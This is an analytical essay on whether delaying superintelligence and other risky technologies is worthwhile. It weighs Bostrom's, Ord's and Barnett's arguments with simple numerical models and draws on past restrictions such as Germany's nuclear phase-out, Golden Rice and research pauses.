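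The effect of advancing progress by a year depends on what ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, humanity skips a year at today's level and gets an extra year at the final level. If progress itself causes the end, say by leading to a weapon that kills everyone, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year at today's level and gains nothing. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

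Suppose humanity now produces 1 unit of value a year, will soon reach 10, and will stay there for a million years. The whole future is then worth about 10 million units. Delaying progress by a year loses 9 units if the end date is fixed, because a year at 10 is replaced by a year at 1. If the delay also pushes the end date back a year, it adds 1 unit. Removing a 1 percent risk of extinction adds 100,000 units.

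A longer future makes safety more valuable, but it doesn't change the value of a one-year advance unless the final level also rises. For a species with a million years ahead of it, Ord finds a one-year advance roughly as good as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and he thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. When readers of the chapter asked about AI, which might advance almost everything else, Ord still thought reducing risk by that amount was easier than bringing AI forward by a year without adding to the danger.

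He advises advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, thereby "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". Delaying one dangerous technology while safety research continues would do this, but slowing all progress equally would not.

### People alive now

Almost everyone in the distant future will owe their existence to decisions like this one, so on a person-affecting view their interests give no reason to hurry or to wait. Bostrom also considered this view in 2003. He wrote that if nobody now alive could expect to benefit from settling space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But if they had even a 1 percent chance of living long enough to benefit, they might gain enormously. They would then have to weigh the risk of dying of old age before they could benefit against the risk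 of dying in a catastrophe.

Bostrom's 2026 paper weighs the benefits and harms of delaying superintelligence for people alive today, and leaves an impersonal analysis for later. It cites 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, so on this view delay is very harmful.

His 97 percent limit on the risk of an immediate launch depends on two estimates of life expectancy. The world average at birth is about 73 and half the world's people are under about 30, so he gives a typical person 40 more years. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

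(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

The limit depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom adds that even an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would make the acceptable chance of building one higher than these limits.

### The old, the ill and the poor

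Even if people have 40 years left to live on average, individuals differ widely, and so do their best launch dates. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. In Bostrom's basic timing model, someone with only 5 years left should want to launch at once. Someone with 10 years left should prefer to wait four months, until the risk is 48 percent, and someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years, until it is 13 percent.

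Even these figures overstate the impatience of the young, because the model spreads the risk of death evenly over a person's life. A 25-year-old American man has only about a 4 percent chance of dying before he is 45. If launching now carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, waiting 20 years improves his chance of living through a successful launch as long as that risk falls below about 6 percent.

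People whose lives are hard also have less to lose and more to gain. If success adds only 20 years of life, someone whose life would become no better should accept a risk of up to 33 percent, but someone whose life would become ten times as good should accept up to 93 percent. Poor people also tend to die earlier. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but people in rich countries still have more years left on average.

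The poor gain from speed only if the benefits reach them. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves that question out of his paper. Some of his critics fear that a few people could use AI to dominate everyone else permanently. If they are right, the people with the least power might have the most to lose from a technically successful launch. A delay that improved the chance of sharing the benefits could then be worth more to them than an earlier launch.

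Who makes the decision also matters. Decision-makers who are neither very old nor seriously ill may want to wait for decades, and their successors may then have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement, but he is less confident of this if a single country or an international body controls the date.

### Priority for the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the people with the least time left to live and the hardest lives gain most from it.

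Suppose half the population expects to live another 10 years and the other half another 60, with the same falling risk as before. Total life-years are highest if everyone waits about 4.2 years, when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. If each year of life for the older half counts double, the best wait is about 2.4 years, when the risk is still 39 percent.

This assumes that the old are worse off because they have fewer years left. Bostrom rejects the alternative view that the young are worse off because they have had fewer years so far. He gives the example of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die of a genetic disease at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. The younger patient doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years.

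Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. He estimates that in rich countries, people around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans, because centenarians have already lived longer and the young can hope to benefit from decades of medical progress. On that measure, giving priority to the worse off again favours speed, though he is less sure that this holds in countries where many infants die.

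Some people think a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. On this view, the old gain less from a launch, while the young could lose the full lives they would probably have had, so the best launch date is much later. Bostrom replies that old age looks unappealing because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure. Even now, many old people want more time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

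This is a good reply to the claim that years after 70 have little value, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about the young. Bostrom judges who is worse off by how long people would live without superintelligence. However, a ten-year-old who dies in a failed launch will have had a far shorter life than almost anyone who dies of old age during a delay. Giving priority to people with short lives therefore adds weight to the deaths in a failed launch as well as to the deaths a launch might prevent.

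### Consent and concern for the future

The patient in Bostrom's surgical analogy can decide for herself whether to have the operation, but a launch would affect everyone at once. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes asking for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. Launching on their behalf because a calculation of life-years favours it would be paternalistic.

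People who die during a delay haven't consented to it either. Still, most people think that exposing someone to a new danger needs her consent more than failing to rescue her from an old one does. A majority vote would give that difference some weight, but it would also let people who can wait outvote the much smaller number who are dying. Seeking consent may therefore lead to a different deployment date than giving priority to the worse off.

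Häggström also complains that Bostrom leaves out what living people want for future generations. Bostrom counts only their concern for people who are already alive. Grandparents may accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

Other critics raised the same point, and Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as correct by itself. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and he sees value in working out what each part implies. He added that governments care little about people in distant millennia. When the critics mentioned rules for nuclear waste and climate change, Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on these than on the present population, and also borrow from future taxpayers to give money to people alive now. The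 critics replied that one can care less about the future without being indifferent to extinction.

They are right, but a mild concern for the future changes Bostrom's results only slightly. Suppose people value humanity's survival after their own deaths as much as 40 more years of life. If the status quo is safe, the risk at which a ban becomes better than a launch falls only from 97 to 94 percent. If they value it as much as another 1,400 years, it falls to 49 percent. In the timing model, if the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for someone with 40 years left then grows from 9.4 to 17 years.

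Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate, because Bostrom chose to begin by publishing the case for existing people and policymakers may act on it. The paper's title and introduction clearly state that it considers only existing people. But anyone who uses the 97 percent figure as advice must defend leaving out nearly everyone who might ever live.

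### Killing 97 percent to save the rest

One reader noticed that Bostrom's comparison also seems to justify a massacre. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can represent the expected fraction of people who die, not just the chance that everyone dies. Suppose a ruler could give 3 percent of people 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97 percent. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the killing would count as an improvement under Bostrom's comparison.

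Almost everyone would find this deal abhorrent. The reader argued that it is still better than a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, because its survivors could continue human civilisation. If so, anyone who cares even slightly about the future should find the launch at least as objectionable. The same comparison applies to the later models, some of which recommend launching at a risk of about 30 percent.

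Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that launching would increase life expectancy if the risk were below 97 percent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people selected by lottery may be worse than letting technological progress continue, even if the consequences are the same. Some egalitarians would reject the inequality a lottery creates, because although everyone has the same chance, the survivors live vastly longer than the people it kills.

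Bostrom's first reply is fair. His second is weaker when applied to the people who decide to launch, because they do more than let progress continue. The inequality also doesn't explain why it would be better for nobody to survive. The example shows, and Bostrom accepts, that a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify an action.

### Would AI successors count?

The impersonal case for delay assumes that a catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argues that an AI takeover wouldn't necessarily do so. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation behind, whereas AIs that replaced humanity could settle the galaxy. If they were conscious or had preferences that mattered morally, their lives might be as valuable as ours, and an impartial utilitarian shouldn't favour one species over the other.

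Barnett accepts that one could still make a utilitarian case for delay, perhaps with evidence that the AIs would have no experiences, would suffer, or would produce less value than humans. He says that people who favour delay rarely offer such evidence, and he suspects that many of them simply want the human species to continue.

He thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but he argues that if their welfare is what matters, the deaths caused by delay must count too. Suppose a ten-year pause cut the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 percent, and that AI could otherwise have prevented all deaths in the meantime. The pause would save 1 percent of people on average, but about 8 percent, or 680 million, would die while it lasted. One critic agreed that this would be a bad trade for someone who gave future lives no weight, but expected a real pause to reduce the risk by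 more than a percentage point a year.

Others answered that the burden of proof was on Barnett. They argued that humans certainly have morally important experiences, while nobody knows whether AIs will. They added that future humans are more likely to care about what we care about, because they will also inherit much of our biology and culture. Barnett replied that developers train AIs on human writing, and that without better evidence, an AI civilisation could as easily be more valuable than ours as less valuable.

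Another answer is that the standard argument has always covered more than our own species. Bostrom's 2003 definition refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, and Ord said that he includes "any worthy successors to homo sapiens" in humanity. For both, the important question is what the successors would be like. A reader discussing Ord's chapter pointed out that future AIs might want something without value and decline to promote anything valuable.

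Barnett's objection can be put in numbers. Let f be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a fraction of the value of a human one. Preventing a takeover then saves 1 − f of the future. If each year of delay carries a 0.1 percent chance of extinction from other causes, with no successors, a utilitarian should wait another year only if that lowers the risk of takeover by more than about

0.1 / (1 − f) percentage points

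The minimum reduction is 0.1 if an AI future would be worthless, 0.2 if it would be half as good as ours, and 1 if it would be nine-tenths as good. If the two would be equally good, no reduction is enough.

Barnett is therefore right that the argument needs a premise about the value of AI lives. But a moderate premise is enough, and complete ignorance does not clearly favour going ahead. Humans who stay in control can still create AI lives if they later conclude that those lives would be better, whereas an AI takeover that creates nothing of value may be impossible to undo. Keeping control therefore has option value, as leaving a wilderness undeveloped does, though this value disappears if humans would never create those lives.

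### Discounting the future

The effect of discounting also depends on whose welfare counts. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, 0.8 percent of people die each year, and there is a further 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction from other causes. The table shows roughly by how many percentage points a year's delay must reduce the risk to be better than launching now.

| Whose welfare counts | No discounting | Discounting at 3% a year |
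|---|---|---|
| People alive now, if success makes life longer but no better | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| People alive now, if success makes life longer and twice as good | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Everyone who might ever live, if success soon makes civilisation vastly more valuable | 0.1 | 2.8 |

For people alive now, discounting favours patience if success only makes life longer and haste if it also makes life much better, as in Bostrom's timing model. Discounting makes the most difference on the impersonal view. Without it, moving an immensely long future back by a year barely changes the future's total value. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the same delay takes about 3 percent off the value of everything that follows the launch. A year of safety research must then achieve more to justify the delay on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting view. An argument for haste based on the vast number of possible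 future people therefore depends on giving less weight to their welfare the later they live.

Ord rejects discounting of this kind. Economists have good reasons to discount money, because people can invest it and gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, but those reasons don't apply to welfare itself. Some people may prefer their own pleasures sooner, but Ord cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, including future generations.

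## What past restrictions cost and whether they ended

The models assume values for how much people lose during a delay and how likely the delay is to end when it should. Nobody can look up either value for a new technology, but governments and scientists have restricted many technologies before, and economists have measured the losses from a few of those restrictions.

### Japan without nuclear power

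In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, which had supplied about 30 percent of its electricity. Power companies burned more expensive fossil fuels instead, and prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Three economists used these regional differences to estimate how many people died because they cut back on heating. In 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population, they found about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014, all linked to very cold weather.

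Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compare deaths from higher prices with deaths from the accident. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation is projected to eventually cause 130. If the rest of the country responded to prices as the 21 cities did, higher prices killed about 4,600 people in four years, more than three times as many as the evacuation and radiation combined.

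But the shutdown could save lives only by preventing later accidents. On these figures, higher prices caused over 1,100 deaths a year, so if we count only deaths, the shutdown was worthwhile only if it prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 14 months. Japan's reactors were surely not that dangerous, although an accident closer to Tokyo could have killed many more people.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) attributes only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use to prices, and most of the rest to government campaigns. The government asked some regions to cut their summer consumption by as much as 15 percent, and it urged households to use fans or set their air conditioners at 28°C. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

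The targets varied between regions and years, mostly according to how much nuclear power a region had lost, so He and Tanaka could compare how deadly hot days were under higher and lower targets. They estimate that the campaigns caused about 7,710 premature deaths a year, nearly seven times the toll that the other study implies for prices. The campaigns may also explain why Neidell and colleagues, whose method looks only at prices, found no extra deaths in summer.

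If He and Tanaka are right, much of the harm came from how the government managed the shortage. It might have saved many lives by telling old people to leave their air conditioning on and asking factories to use less power. The cost of a restriction therefore depends partly on policies unrelated to the restricted technology.

### Germany's return to coal

Germany also closed reactors after Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained an algorithm on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and power plants, then used it to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even though Germany was building wind and solar power quickly.

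*The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) estimates that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. Of this, $8.7 billion was for 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution, $1.8 billion for carbon dioxide and $1.6 billion for more expensive electricity. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution deaths.

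The estimate depends on how one values those deaths. The working paper values each at $7.9 million, but air pollution mostly kills people who are old or already ill. Valuing the years of life they lost instead would give a lower figure.

Deschenes (2022) acknowledges in *Out of phase* that the benefits of the phase-out are harder to measure. The Toulouse School of Economics puts them at under $200 million a year, while the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports an upper estimate of $2 billion from the working paper. A rough calculation suggests that the phase-out was a mistake even if these figures are too low. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined 14,000 years, roughly, with two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have such an accident about once in 700 years. For the phase-out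 to be worth even the lowest estimate of its cost, €3 billion a year, the accident would have to do about €2 trillion of damage.

This calculation is possible only because nuclear power has a long record. Economists can estimate how many people coal pollution kills each year, but a meltdown that a shutdown prevented does not appear in the data. For a technology without a record, economists using the same method might be able to estimate the losses from a restriction well but only guess at the harm it prevents.

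### Golden Rice

Japan and Germany restricted nuclear power when it was already in use, but Golden Rice shows what people may lose when a technology never comes into use. Scientists engineered the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

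*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over roughly a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. In the paper's model, which uses quasi-option value, a government knows the health benefits but worries about other costs, political or environmental, and expects to learn at some unknown date whether those worries are justified. It can approve the rice now or wait until then. Wesseler and Zilberman calculate that waiting makes sense only if the feared costs are at least $199 million a year.

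That figure is how large the Indian government's worry about the rice would have to be for its behaviour to be rational, though the government's real reasons may have been quite different. The figure doesn't measure harm from the rice or money spent opposing it.

Critics objected that the rice was not ready in 2002, when planting could have begun under the model's assumptions. In *Golden Rice* (2016), Wesseler and Zilberman reply that experienced breeders had expected it to be ready by then, and that regulation slowed the breeding. Because each genetic insertion needed its own costly approval, developers bred only one into local varieties instead of testing many at once.

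This reply is only partly convincing. The first Golden Rice contained 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and later versions had up to 35, so rice planted in 2002 would have done much less for children's health. The starting date also affects the estimated loss disproportionately. The model assumes that farmers adopt the seed gradually, so the benefits start small and grow, and halving the delay would reduce the estimated loss by more than half.

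The critics also argued that other methods can prevent vitamin A deficiency. This objection is relevant because a delay does harm only to the extent that the technology would have worked better than what people use instead. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that supplements and better diets had been available for years without solving the problem in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

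### Four pauses

A delay can also end too late or too early. In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses or for antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

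Scientists learned little about the danger during those seven months. Most of the evidence came from later experiments under the rules. In one, mice rarely caught a mouse virus from bacteria that carried its DNA. The American government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit more than a pause, since people used the technology cautiously and raised the limit as they learned more.

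The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted much longer. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It also commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits. An advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of the experiments needed extra oversight. There was too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate with any confidence how likely those experiments were to start a pandemic. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

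Germany's nuclear moratorium of March 2011 was supposed to last three months. As Jarvis and colleagues recount, the government suspended its plan to keep reactors running longer and took eight older ones offline for testing. A safety commission reported in May that German plants could withstand floods and power failures better than Fukushima had. The government nevertheless closed the eight reactors permanently and decided to close the rest by 2022. The last three shut down in April 2023.

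About 250,000 people had protested after the Fukushima accident, and an earlier government had drawn up a plan to phase out nuclear power. Chancellor Angela Merkel said the accident had changed her mind because it happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan. If so, she already knew what she needed to know when the testing began. The tests had no quasi-option value because good results did not change the decision.

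OpenAI's pause in 2026 was much shorter. According to Anews, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October to work on safety and security. Eleven days may be enough to correct a known fault, but not to determine whether much more capable models will be safe.

In three of these cases, the people in charge of the pause wanted the work to continue. Berg's group wanted to do the experiments, American health agencies wanted to fund research on viruses, and OpenAI said that pausing hurt its competitive position. The German government, by contrast, answered to voters who had long disliked nuclear power. This suggests that who controls a pause and what they want may affect its length more than what anyone learns during it. A pause run by people eager to resume will probably end, but it may end before the danger has passed.

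### Could an AI pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, who doubts that an AI takeover would destroy all future value, argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that temporary restrictions on AI could easily become indefinite. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments will delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. They could ban it outright, keep extending a temporary pause as Germany did, or impose rules that nobody can meet. He compared the last possibility to American nuclear power, whose capacity has hardly grown since 1990 although building new plants is legal.

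Barnett thinks an AI pause would be extended by default if companies had to prove their systems safe, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. Governments might also keep the pause in place because they feared a sudden leap in capability when it ended. People who wanted to protect their jobs would support extending it.

Barnett's historical examples are less worrying than they first appear. He counts the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a moratorium that became permanent, but few people regret it, and countries could still test underground. A permanent restriction is a failure only if people would be better off without it. Barnett also chose his examples to illustrate two types of moratorium, so we can't use them to calculate how often a pause becomes permanent.

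Another part of Barnett's argument suggests that a ban would not be permanent. He thinks only a world government with intrusive surveillance could keep one going for more than a few decades. Training an AI with human-level abilities might eventually take about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost around $1 million when he was writing. Computing power has halved in price every two to three years, so even a ban that raised the price of hardware by 1,000 percent might delay such an AI by only a decade. Any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. Barnett points out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, although the rewards for being one are much smaller.

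One critic replied that people would abandon a pause long before they accepted totalitarian rule. If that is true, a permanent ban is unlikely, but so is a long pause that ends at the right time. The pause might end when the least cautious country stops complying, whether or not researchers have made the technology safe.

Another critic wanted the restrictions on each kind of system to end once experts were satisfied that it was safe. This would avoid a single decision to lift the whole pause, but it would leave Barnett's problem of deciding what counts as sufficient evidence. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares, who support a ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

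### How much permanence matters

In the launch example, wait and repair has an expected utility of 90.25, launching now has 90, and a permanent ban has 10. If the wait turns into a permanent ban with probability q, its expected utility is

90.25(1 − q) + 10q

This falls below 90 once q exceeds about 0.3 percent. No historical record could show that q is that small, because ruling out a higher value with 95 percent confidence would take nearly a thousand similar pauses, all of which had ended.

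The threshold is low because repair has only a small advantage when the initial risk is 10 percent. The threshold is much higher for more dangerous technologies. The table also includes a pause that ends before anyone has repaired anything. In that case, people lose 5 percent of the value of success and still launch at the original risk.

| Risk of an immediate launch | Launch now | Wait and repair, if all goes well | Chance of a permanent ban that cancels the advantage | Chance of ending with no repair that cancels the advantage |
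|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90.25 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 20% | 80 | 85.5 | 7% | 58% |
| 30% | 70 | 80.75 | 15% | 75% |
| 50% | 50 | 71.25 | 35% | 89% |

The last two columns treat each failure separately, though a real pause could fail either way. A permanent ban is the worse failure at every level of risk shown. At a risk of 30 percent, cutting the chance of a permanent ban by one percentage point justifies accepting up to about five more points of risk that the pause ends with nothing repaired. This favours pauses that expire unless a government renews them. The argument is weaker for people content with the present. If the status quo is worth 50 instead of 10, the same cut justifies accepting only up to about two more points.

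The risk that a delay becomes permanent matters even to people who care about the distant future and would lose almost nothing from a short delay. Halving a 10 percent risk raises the chance of success only from 90 to 95 percent, and that gain would be canceled if the chance of the delay becoming permanent were above about 5 percent.

No technology that people have paused offered gains or posed dangers as large as those of a transformative technology. Larger gains would give people a stronger motive to end a pause, but larger dangers would give them a stronger motive to extend it, so we cannot tell from past cases even whether q would be higher or lower for such a technology.

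### Restricting a technology before it exists

Some scientists have tried to avoid the harm of delay by acting before anyone depends on the technology. In December 2024, 38 of them warned in the *Science* article "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale.

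Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists, some of whom had been working towards it, thought it would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to, unless convincing evidence emerges that the danger is not real. They would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make longer-lasting drugs.

No mirror bacteria exist to test, so the evidence that they would be dangerous comes from reasoning about biology and from experiments on mirror molecules. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about nuclear power, and some of the predicted harms may turn out to be impossible. But the restriction gives up very little, even if it never ends, because chemists can already make small mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. If success were worth only 11 and the status quo 10, a permanent ban would be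 better than launching whenever the risk was above about 9 percent.
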